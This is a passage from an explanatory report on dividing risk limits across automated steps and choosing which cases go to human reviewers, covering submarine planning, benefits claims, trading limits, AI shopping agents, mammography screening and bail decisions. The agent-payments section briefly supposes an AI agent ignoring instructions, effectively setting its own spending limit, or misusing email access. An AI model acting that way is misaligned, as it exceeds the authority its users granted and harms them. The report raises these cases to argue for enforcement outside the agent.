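For example, a mission with four steps and a total risk limit of 1% might start with a limit of 0.25% for each step. At two steps, the route is far enough from danger that the actual risk is only 0.01% at each. If the algorithm closes 70% of the gap between the limit and the actual risk, the limits for these two steps drop to 0.082% each and the limits for the other two rise to 0.418% each. The total is still 1%, but the submarine can now go closer to the seafloor where this helps. No round makes the plan worse, though the algorithm may stop before it finds the best division of risk.

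### What an efficient split gains

Ono and Williams tested the algorithm on a simulated submarine, modelled on one from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute, with real depth data from the bay. The submarine had to stay as low as possible for 20 steps of five seconds each, with at most a 5% chance of hitting the seafloor. They compared the algorithm with two older methods. Ellipsoidal relaxation is quick and spreads the risk uniformly over the steps. Particle control simulates random futures, 20 in this case, and limits how many end in failure.

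| Method | Actual chance of hitting the seafloor | Average height (lower is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | Below 0.001% | 99.3 | 1.9 seconds |
| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 | 4.1 seconds |
| Particle control | 8.5% | 51.1 | 481.2 seconds |

Iterative risk allocation cut the average height by 44% compared with ellipsoidal relaxation, largely by allocating more risk to critical points such as the top of an underwater mountain. Particle control achieved an even lower average height, but it exceeded the risk limit and took eight minutes to plan 100 seconds of movement. Ono and Williams found a similar pattern in *Iterative Risk Allocation* when they averaged results over 237 random problems. Their algorithm had an average cost of 0.0906, compared with 0.3502 for ellipsoidal relaxation, and a failure rate of 3.8% under a 5% limit. All of these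 tests were favourable because the simulated disturbances followed the distribution that the planner assumed.

An efficient split uses more of the permitted risk than an inefficient one. Under a 1% limit, Ono and colleagues found that plans with an equal split failed about 0.02% of the time and plans with an optimised split 0.96% of the time. Optimising improved the objective value by 8%, from 0.726 to 0.666 (lower is better), but made failure over 40 times as common. Both methods kept to the limit, but someone who had chosen 1% as a loose upper bound and was used to seeing hardly any failures would be unpleasantly surprised after switching to the optimised split. Whoever sets a limit should therefore assume that the system will use all of it.

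How a risk budget is divided can matter a lot even when nobody optimises the division. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three fixed ways of spreading one budget over the steps of a control problem. It reports that giving more risk to later steps allowed a control input 47% larger than giving them less, but the output broke its true limit 1.74% of the time instead of 0.25%.

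Equal splits are still common, partly because they are quick to compute. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) calls a constant allocation the standard approximation and uses one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same summed bound but allocates the risk while the system is running.

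### The price of a cap

The cheapest split may put most of the risk on one group of people. For example, a benefits agency might use a pipeline with two stages. The first checks documents and wrongly refuses a claimant with probability d₁. The second makes the payment and sends it to the wrong account, at the public's expense, with probability d₂. A claim refused at the first stage never reaches the second, so the two failures can't both happen to one claim, and the total risk is d₁ + d₂. The agency limits this total to 1%.

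Suppose that safety costs, in pounds per claim,

9 ln(1/d₁) + ln(1/d₂),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving the risk of a wrongful refusal then costs £6.24 per claim, while halving the risk of a misdirected payment costs only 69p. To save money, the software shifts risk to the first stage until a further small shift would save nothing. This happens when 9/d₁ = 1/d₂, so the first stage ends up with nine-tenths of the risk.

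| Split (d₁ and d₂) | Wrongful refusals per 10,000 claims | Misdirected payments per 10,000 claims | Cost per claim (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.5% and 0.5%) | 50 | 50 | 53.0 |
| Efficient (0.9% and 0.1%) | 90 | 10 | 49.3 |
| First stage capped at 0.6% (0.6% and 0.4%) | 60 | 40 | 51.6 |

An official who thinks 90 wrongful refusals are too many can cap the first stage at 0.6%. That choice raises the cost by £2.3 per claim. At 10,000 claims a month, the agency pays about £23,000 more each month to turn 30 wrongful refusals into misdirected payments, or roughly £750 for each.

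The official might do better by spending the same money on a tighter total limit, which would bring the total down to about 0.8%, with 72 wrongful refusals and 8 misdirected payments. The cap prevents 12 more wrongful refusals but allows 32 more misdirected payments, so it is the better choice only if a wrongful refusal is at least 2.7 times as bad as a misdirected payment.

Even the total limit implies a price for a failure. At the efficient split, preventing one more failure would cost the agency about £1,000, so if it stops at 1%, it is acting as though a failure does about £1,000 of harm. The agency did not name this price in advance, but it can still calculate it and judge whether it is reasonable.

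### When the estimates are wrong

Dividing a limit into small pieces requires much more precise estimates. A 1% limit split equally over 20 steps leaves 0.05% for each. Certifying a 0.05% limit would take 5,990 error-free labels, by the same calculation that gave 59 for a 5% limit.

One remedy is to subtract a margin for error. *CENTRY* (2026), which describes a method for monitoring the risks of AI systems, divides a total failure probability δ equally among three components and *T* future steps. Each estimated risk must then be no higher than

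δ/(3*T*) − ε,

where ε is the allowance for calibration error. With a total of 6% and ten steps, each piece gets 0.2%. If the estimates could be off by 0.05%, the system has to keep every estimate at or below 0.15%. If they could be off by more than 0.2%, no plan can qualify. *CENTRY* acknowledges that an equal split need not be efficient and suggests tailoring it when better information is available.

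Another remedy is to assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. The constraints in *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* have to hold for every distribution with a given mean and covariance. This protection can require a much larger margin. To keep the risk at a single boundary to 1%, a planner that assumes a bell curve needs a margin of 2.3 standard deviations, while one that allows for any distribution with the same mean and variance needs almost 10.

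A cap on one stage is a cruder protection, and it can backfire. Suppose wrongful refusals in the benefits example are twice as likely as the agency estimates. The efficient split has a total failure rate of 1.9%, and the capped split 1.6%. But if misdirected payments are the ones twice as likely as estimated, the efficient split fails 1.1% of the time and the capped split 1.4%. To choose a cap that helps, the official therefore needs some private information about which estimate is doubtful, such as a recent change in the documents that claimants send.

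### When failures coincide or differ in kind

Boole's inequality holds however closely the failures are related, so correlation can't raise the chance of at least one failure above the sum of the allotments, but it can make the plan too cautious. Ono and colleagues show that if all the steps fail together, the true risk under an equal split is the limit divided by the number of steps, so 20 steps under a 5% limit would have a true risk of 0.25%. If the failures are independent, a 1% limit gives a true risk of about 0.99%. They think most practical problems are closer to independence, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another.

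Correlation between claims is more dangerous. With a 1% failure rate and 10,000 independent claims, the agency can expect around 100 failures every month. If a single fault affects every claim, the same 1% could mean a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail together. The airline records that misled HMRC caused somewhat correlated failures, because one gap in the data affected many families at once.

An agency that fears a disastrous month should limit the probability that its total losses exceed a stated amount. A limit on average cost doesn't protect against such a month. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that a strategy can keep its expected cost within budget and still have a substantial chance of going far over.

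Correlation also undermines checks that are meant to back each other up. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% (10% of 10%) if their misses are independent, but up to 10% if they miss the same errors. A reviewer who relies on the software's score may well miss what the software missed.

A single limit on total risk treats every failure as equally bad, which is a poor fit when one failure could kill someone and another only spoils the view. In simulations of an automated air taxi, Ono and colleagues set three separate limits. The taxi could have up to a 10% chance of failing to use the right runways and up to a 10% chance of failing to fly over the scenic area, but its chance of entering a no-fly zone had to stay below 0.01%. A planner that ignored uncertainty had a 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone, at a cost of 24.2 per flight. With the three limits, the chance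 fell to 0.003% and the cost rose to 27.5. Under one combined limit, the software could have accepted more risk to the passengers to improve the chance of flying over the scenic area.

A risk limit also needs to specify the period it covers. A submarine operator who allows a 1% risk of loss each day has a 63% chance of losing the vehicle within 100 days, if the days are independent.

### Limits on automated trading

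Stockbrokers have used overall limits on automated decisions for years, but these limits generally cap money instead of probability. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out the American market access rule, which applies to brokers and dealers who trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker must set a total credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its systems must reject any order that would exceed them. The broker can divide these totals by sector or security. A separate check rejects single orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. The rule doesn't name loss limits or position limits, which cap how much of a security a firm may hold, though a firm could use either to keep its exposure down.

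This resembles risk allocation, because a person chooses the total and software applies it to each order. One advantage of a cap on exposure is that it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a bad trade is. But according to *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a broker needs "reasonable business judgment" to choose the cap, and should be ready to show why it chose that figure and how the figure limits its exposure. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

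A limit on total risk works only if the firm counts the risk from all its systems. If a broker runs four trading systems and gives each a $10 million limit, a customer could reach $40 million without breaching any of them. The SEC staff tell brokers with several stand-alone systems to coordinate them, but some still fail to. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, lists firms that never considered the combined effect of their controls. For instance, they did not add up one customer's messages across different trading venues.

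FINRA also found firms that changed limits during the day without requiring approval, or had no procedure for ending temporary increases. It recommends a documented process for requesting and approving temporary increases and for returning limits to their old values afterward. Some firms use "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, and "soft" blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. For soft blocks, FINRA suggests that the employee record a reason and that a supervisor separately review it. A firm can then see how often its staff let orders past a limit, and why.

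### Spending limits for AI agents

An AI agent that shops for someone raises the same problem for a household. According to the documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy". When an agent buys instead, it is unclear how to verify that the user authorised a particular purchase, how a merchant can know that the request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it doesn't.

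The AP2 specification uses signed documents called mandates, with one type for the checkout and another for the payment. The shopping agent drafts both after working out its task, then obtains the signed versions through a "trusted surface". Zinc, a vendor that describes a slightly different set of mandates, gives examples of what a user might authorise in advance: $500 in total, groceries only, for 30 days, from approved merchants.

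The agent can then buy something later without asking again. According to Eco, another vendor, the agent signs the final purchase with its own key, and the verifying parties check the purchase against every constraint the user signed. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, which limits how long a forgotten permission can do damage.

These constraints cap the loss from an agent's mistakes but don't make mistakes less likely. An agent could spend the whole $500 on groceries nobody will eat without breaking any of the rules. The user also has to track the total, much as a broker does, because ten mandates for $500 each permit $5,000 of spending. The agent drafts the mandate, so a user who approves every prompt without reading it lets the agent set its own limit.

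*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* extends Ono and Williams's method to several agents that share one risk limit. The user sets the total risk allowed, and the agents divide it through a kind of market. The price of taking risk is adjusted until the agents' total demand for risk matches the limit, a process called tatonnement.

In the submarine simulations, the planner itself kept the route within the limit. This is reasonable for an algorithm whose steps an engineer can inspect, but much riskier for an AI agent that might misread or ignore its instructions.

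Neither the trading rule nor AP2 leaves enforcement to the party being limited. A broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own credit limit in the middle of the day. AP2 requires validation to take place in deterministic code, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, even when an AI agent is the validating party. The shopping agent therefore can't get a $600 purchase approved under a $500 limit by giving a persuasive explanation. But the check covers only what passes through it, and a payment limit won't stop an agent with access to someone's email from sending a message that gets them fired.

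## Choosing which cases go to a person

With a single threshold, software has to pay or refuse every claim, including the most uncertain ones. Referral adds a third option, sending the case to a person. Because reviewers' time is limited, a referral rule also determines whose cases get human attention.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The simplest referral rule is the reject option, which C. K. Chow set out in 1970. It lets a classifier decline to answer at a fixed cost. Let an error cost 1 and let declining cost *t*. If the calibrated score is *x*, the better of the two automatic decisions is wrong with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is smaller. The system should therefore decline when

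min(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *t*.

If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should hand over every case that scores between 0.2 and 0.8.

This rule assigns the same penalty to every case it hands over, whether the person who receives it is an expert or guessing. Learning to defer, which computer scientists have developed since about 2018, replaces the fixed penalty with an estimate of how well the person would do on each case. Designers train the system on past cases for which they know both the right answer and the person's decision. *When Should Humans Step In* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as a policy that either accepts the software's prediction or defers the whole decision to a human. Such a policy might leave a case that scores 0.5 with the software if people do no better on such cases, and send one that scores 0.9 to a person if people nearly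 always get that kind right.

Past decisions can mislead designers because people behave differently under a new rule. A caseworker who knows the software has already dealt with the easy claims will approach the rest differently, and one who sees a high-confidence score may make less effort.

### Comparing people with software at each score

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, start from a quantity that already includes these reactions. They define V(*x*) as the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated score of *x*. Software acting alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If both errors are equally bad and human time is free, the best rule is to refer a case when

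V(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the software, because they could always copy its answer. Automation improves accuracy only at scores where people should have followed the software more often than they did.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, they must be equally accurate on cases shown as 0.7 whether all of those cases actually scored 0.7 or half scored 0.5 and half 0.9. If that holds, researchers can measure V(*x*) once and use it to predict the results of any referral rule. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by predicting the results before running the experiment.

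In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a better chance of winning $20 if their probability estimates were accurate.

The participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying GPT-4o. But when GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, 12 percentage points better than GPT-4o. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than it did. The best rule was therefore to refer statements with probabilities between 0.33 and 0.69 to a person and automate the rest.

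Participants did badly on the confident AI scores mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight participants gave the AI's score would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate themselves. Training that helps one group of reviewers may therefore do little for another.

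In the second stage, in September 2024, new participants worked under five different arrangements.

| Arrangement | First-stage estimate | Second-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Software decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three possible scores | 73.2% | 72.5% |
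| People decide everything and see the exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Letting GPT-4o decide every case was about 73.3% accurate. This was slightly more accurate than having people decide every case with its advice, but 1.6 points less accurate than the best arrangement, which split the cases between GPT-4o and people.

Most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases. Showing people the score on the referred statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Reviewers learn little from a score near the middle. When people had to decide every case, however, AI advice added 3.5 points, and three coarse levels worked as well as exact scores.

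The estimates were all within 1.6 points of the results. A prediction based on how people performed without AI would have done worse, putting their accuracy at 61% in the lowest of the three coarse levels and 74% in the highest. The actual figures were 73% and 78%, and the estimates from V(*x*) were 73% and 79%.

An agency should copy the method but not the numbers, which come from amateurs who, without AI advice, scored only a few points above the roughly 65% they would have got by calling every statement true. A caseworker who can phone a claimant has better private information, so V(*x*) might be higher and the range for referral wider.

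### When the software improves

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They had both models score 5,000 of the statements and combined the new scores with V(*x*) from the first stage.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the software alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements referred under the best rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |
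| Gain from the best rule over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Accuracy if people decide everything with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |

People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but they would hardly improve overall accuracy. Most of the statements referred to people when Sol is used have scores near the edge of the referral range, where a person is only slightly more accurate than the software. Gaining one extra correct answer takes about 20 referrals with GPT-4o and roughly 35 with Sol. On these estimates, requiring a person to decide every statement would have slightly improved on GPT-4o alone, but it would make Sol's results 3.4 points worse.

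No one has tested the Sol estimates on new participants. They rest on the assumption that people faced with a score of 0.5 from Sol would do as well as people faced with one from GPT-4o, which had no web access in the experiment. This may overestimate how well people would do. If Sol is still uncertain whether a statement is true after searching the web, someone with a search engine and 47 seconds, the average time in the first stage, may not be able to tell either.

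Sol may also be more accurate than its score indicates. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Whatever the exact figures, an agency that upgrades its software should recalculate its referral range, because the old range may send people cases where their review no longer improves the decision.

### What a review has to earn

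The V(*x*) rule counts errors but treats reviewers' time as free. To include that cost in the claims example, suppose that each error does £1,000 of harm, whichever way it goes, that a review costs £50, and that reviewers are wrong 15% of the time. Reviewing a claim then costs

£50 + 0.15 × £1,000 = £200.

An automatic decision costs £1,000 × min(*x*, 1 − *x*), so review is cheaper when the score is between 0.20 and 0.80. This is Chow's rule with *t* = 0.2, except that *t* now includes the cost of the reviewer's mistakes as well as their wages.

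| Score | Claims | Automatic decision | Loss if automatic (£) | Loss if reviewed (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7,000 | Pay | 140,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | Pay | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | Pay | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.70 | 500 | Refuse | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 10,000 | | 740,000 | 2,000,000 |

With no review, the agency loses £740,000 a month. If it refers cases in the 0.30 and 0.70 bands to reviewers, the loss falls to £590,000. If people review every case, the loss rises to £2,000,000. Most of that increase comes from the 0.02 band, where reviewers make far more mistakes than the software does.

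Making reviews free would widen the range for referral only to 0.15–0.85, so the software would still be the better choice for claims scoring 0.10. Reviewers' accuracy matters more. If they were wrong 25% of the time, a review would cost £300, and the agency would gain nothing from reviewing either of the two middle bands. The fact-checkers, who were wrong 38% of the time on the most doubtful statements, would not be worth employing here.

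An agency therefore needs to know its reviewers' error rate, ideally at each score, before it can justify a referral rule. A single average could hide that reviewers are good at spotting forged payslips in the 0.70 band but poor at judging the household arrangements that put claims in the 0.30 band.

### Who gets the last 500 reviews

Suppose the agency can review only 500 claims a month but has 1,500 worth reviewing. It could review the whole 0.70 band or half of the 0.30 band.

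| Use of the reviews | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 590 | 740 |
| All of the 0.70 band | 22.5 | 642.5 | 665 |
| Half of the 0.30 band | 202.5 | 462.5 | 665 |

Both plans leave 665 errors on average and cost the same, so we can't use accuracy to decide who should get the reviews. Moving the reviews from the 0.70 band to the 0.30 band prevents 180 wrongful payments but causes 180 wrongful refusals.

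The tie comes from the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. If the agency thinks a wrongful refusal is even slightly worse, it should review the 0.70 band, where the software would otherwise refuse 150 valid claims. If it thinks a wrongful payment is slightly worse, it should review the 0.30 band. The ratio that sets the threshold therefore also determines which band to review. As long as neither error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as the other, the automatic decisions stay the same and only the choice of band to review changes.

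Review helps some valid claimants and harms others. In the 0.70 band, a valid claimant faces certain refusal without a review and a 15% chance of refusal with one. In the 0.30 band, a valid claimant would have been paid automatically, so a review brings delay and a 15% chance of being refused. An agency that promises claimants "a human decision" should say whether it will review claims that would otherwise be refused or claims that would otherwise be paid.

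The second plan also has to leave out 500 claimants with the same score as the 500 it reviews. Reviewing claims in order of arrival would treat people differently according to the day of the month they applied. A lottery would avoid this and give the agency a fair comparison between similar claims with and without review.

The agency should also ask whether 500 reviews is the right number. Each additional review in either band costs £50 and prevents £150 of harm on average. A manager with a fixed staffing budget may consider only the £50 cost, especially if much of the harm falls on claimants.

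### Risk-based reading in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which involved about 106,000 women in Sweden, tested matching human attention to risk. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, where breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

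The software's developer set the scale so that roughly 10% of examinations would get each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the riskiest tenth or so, not that the woman has a particular probability of cancer. This makes the workload easy to predict. If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, the average falls from 2 readings to 1.1, a drop of 45%, which is close to the actual drop of 44.2%.

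The researchers checked safety partway through. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the rates in the full trial were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a 29% increase that is unlikely to be due to chance.

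Some of the cancers that screening finds might never have caused harm, so finding more of them doesn't prove that a programme is better. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported final results of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

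The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it did so by a small margin. It did not show that they fell, because the confidence interval includes an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 cases among so many women could easily be due to chance.

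Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is encouraging but partly restates the higher detection rate, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening and interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found, and the rest from the fall in interval cancers.

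The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the referral rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out that the software also gave radiologists decision support, and Lund University says the software marked suspicious areas on the images. These marks may have helped a single radiologist do better. The women also came from four screening sites in southwest Sweden, and all the readings used one company's software.

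A person still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports reducing human attention to low-risk cases but not eliminating it. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared different combinations of readers on the same women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in that study, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

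A software update can change which women the same referral rule sends to a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The share of screening-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers that did so barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers, which appeared after the screening, would therefore have had only one reader with either version, though some may not have been visible at the time.

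### Unequal access to review

A referral rule can treat every score alike and still refer some groups more often than others. Software's predictions tend to be less certain for people who are underrepresented in its training data, so a rule that refers uncertain cases will refer a larger share of those people.

Suppose that 5% of valid claimants in one group score 0.30 and go to a reviewer, compared with 20% in another group that the software has rarely seen. The rest score low enough for automatic payment. If reviewers wrongly refuse 15% of the valid claims they see from each group, they will refuse 0.75% of all valid claimants in the first group and 3% in the second. Valid claimants in the second group are four times as likely to be refused, even though the reviewers have no bias. If the uncertain claims instead scored 0.70 and would be refused automatically without review, the same unequal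 referral would save a larger share of valid claimants in the second group from refusal.

Rules based on confidence alone miss this distinction. *Unequal Uncertainty* defines confidence as ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the software assigns to its predicted answer. Confidence is zero when *p* is 0.5 and rises with *p*. Claims scoring 0.30 and 0.70 both have a confidence of 0.42, so any confidence threshold treats them the same, although a valid claimant should be better off without review in one band and with it in the other.

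*Unequal Uncertainty* is mainly about selective abstention, in which the software withholds its prediction from a human decision-maker when its confidence is too low. The person then decides those cases without AI help. If predictions for one group are uncertain more often, its members are more exposed to whatever biases people bring to unaided decisions. Research that the paper reviews also found that letting a model abstain can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and can even reduce accuracy for groups that already had the least accurate predictions.

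The paper's preferred alternative is selective friction, which is meant to slow the decision-maker down when confidence in a prediction is low. The decision-maker always sees the prediction, but sees the confidence level only when it is low, perhaps with a warning or an extra step before they can continue. For example, a caseworker might see only "likely valid" for a claim scoring 0.02, but "likely valid, 70% confidence" for one scoring 0.30.

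Selective friction keeps a person involved in every decision, so it is a poor substitute for referral when volumes are high. In the claims example, having people decide every claim would cost far more than referring the two middle bands, unless the warnings and predictions made reviewers much more accurate. Selective friction makes more sense where people already decide every case, or among the cases an agency has referred.

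The fact-checking experiment suggests that an agency could show uncertain predictions in referred cases, for the sake of openness, without expecting to lose accuracy. But the experiment was about statements rather than people, so it can't show whether friction leads to more equal treatment of groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* also acknowledges that people often struggle to interpret confidence scores and that both methods can lead to unlawful discrimination.

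A more direct remedy is to reduce the difference in uncertainty between groups. If the software's predictions are uncertain for a group because it was trained on too few similar claims, the agency can use the reviewers' findings on those claims to improve it. Meanwhile, the agency should track how often each group's valid claims go to review and how those reviews turn out. The agency could instead set a different referral threshold for each group, but *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that explicitly treating groups differently can itself be direct discrimination.

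### Failures the score cannot see

All these rules depend on the software being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. In HMRC's airline records, for example, families who came home to Northern Ireland by road looked the same as families who had emigrated. Software trained on data from a country where most such records meant emigration would give these families a high score, and no rule based on the score would refer them to a person.

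*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a category as a set of cases that a decision-maker can't tell apart. People and software have different categories because they have different information. A self-driving car may not know about a big sports event nearby, while its driver may not know about a hidden driveway ahead. In the paper's model, the person decides when to hand a case to the machine by comparing their own expected performance with the machine's across all the cases that look the same to them.

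The most accurate software overall may not be the best to delegate to. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that books flights. If people never use it for business trips, its designer should stop training it on those and improve it on personal trips, even if it then gets worse at business travel. People may change what they delegate in response, so the designer may have to repeat the process. In simulations, this often produced a good result but not always the best one, which is computationally hard to find in general. A benefits agency can apply the same idea by judging its software mainly on the claims it will decide alone.

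People can also use their knowledge to write referral rules before the software runs. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this on moderating online comments. Participants searched for keywords, looked at how a model classified the comments containing them, and chose the keywords for which they trusted the model. The model could then act only on comments that contained one of those keywords. A benefits agency might similarly let software act on travel records unless the claimant lives near a land border.

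In an experiment with 240 online workers, these rules made the model's reports of toxic comments more reliable than when it worked alone. The model and the participants' rules together also beat simple keyword rules without AI when the model had learned from comments like those it was judging. When its training data came from elsewhere, the participants' rules helped, but not enough to beat the keyword rules. This is discouraging because an unfamiliar setting is where an agency would most want people to identify the model's weak points.

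A pipeline can also refer part of every case to a person, instead of referring some cases in full. Tan and colleagues tried this with peer review of about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model assessed ten aspects of each paper, such as novelty or clarity, and the system used human assessments for only some of those aspects. With 20–30% of the human input, it predicted the final review score about as well as a system that had all of it.

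In the simplest version of their method, an aspect is worth asking a person about if it matters a lot to the final decision and the AI's assessment leaves much uncertainty about what the person would say. The chosen aspects can be the same for every paper, so the AI doesn't need to identify which papers it has misjudged. Similarly, in HMRC's early payroll check, staff looked for one important fact that the airline data couldn't supply. The peer-review result measures only how well the system predicts reviewers' scores, which may differ from the quality of the papers.

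None of these methods will catch a problem that nobody has thought of, so the agency also needs to check some automatic decisions at random. In the claims example, it might review 50 a month from the 8,500 claims that the software pays without review. If a hidden fault affects 5% of those claims, each sample has a 92% chance of including at least one affected claim, although the reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

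If the reviewers' verdicts replaced the software's decisions, these 50 reviews would cost about £8,300 more than not reviewing the claims, mostly because reviewers who are wrong 15% of the time would refuse about seven valid claims. The agency can instead pay the claims whatever the reviewers decide and use the reviews only to look for faults. It then spends £2,500 on reviewers' time, and no claimant loses money because of a random check.

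## Testing whether overrides improve decisions

An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation in a single case. A caseworker who pays a claim that the software recommended refusing may have noticed a payslip that the software misread, or she may have believed a good liar. The agency's records look the same either way, so it can't learn whether overrides help by counting them. The obvious ways of comparing people's results with the software's also give wrong answers.

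### Why raw comparisons mislead

Judges deciding bail often see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation first. Some defendants they release miss a court date or get arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. An ideal test of whether judges improve on the algorithm would compare the misconduct rate under the judges with the rate if the algorithm had decided every case.

Nobody learns whether detained defendants would have missed court if released. The algorithm would have released some of them, and we can't tell how those releases would have turned out. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject, and employers with people they don't hire.

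Guessing the missing outcomes reveals little about whether judges do better than the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed first that every detained defendant would have behaved well, and then that every one would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

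Judges also differ in their values. A judge who releases 95% of defendants will usually see more misconduct than one who releases 70%, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. The stricter judge may think that misconduct does more harm, or that jail does less. A threshold settles this disagreement about how to weigh the harms. The disagreement has nothing to do with skill, so a fair test has to separate differences in values from differences in skill.

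### Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues solved both problems using records from a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Their method has six steps.

1. Find cases that reach judges more or less at random. The city's bail court ran day and night, with judges working shifts on a rota, so which judge a defendant got depended largely on the time of arrest. After allowing for the shift, the judges' caseloads should be alike, and differences in their results should come from the judges.
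2. Choose a risk score as a cut-off and look only at defendants who score at or below it. An algorithm using that cut-off would release all of them. For each judge, calculate what share of this group the judge released and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot the judges' results, draw a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The misconduct rate at that point is an estimate for the whole group, including the people whom judges detained.
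4. Repeat this for other cut-offs. The result is a curve of the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate.
5. Compare each judge with the point on the curve that has the same release rate.
6. Allow for luck. Some judges had few cases, so a statistical correction estimates what share of judges are truly better or worse than the algorithm.

The fifth step gives the measure of discretion:

effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

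If a judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them, the effect is zero. It is positive if the judge is worse than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants, and negative if the judge is better.

A hypothetical example shows how to recover the missing outcomes. Suppose each judge gets 1,000 defendants, 800 of whom score at or below a cut-off.

| | Share of the 800 released | Misconduct among those released |
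|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 10% |
| Judge B | 90% | 11% |
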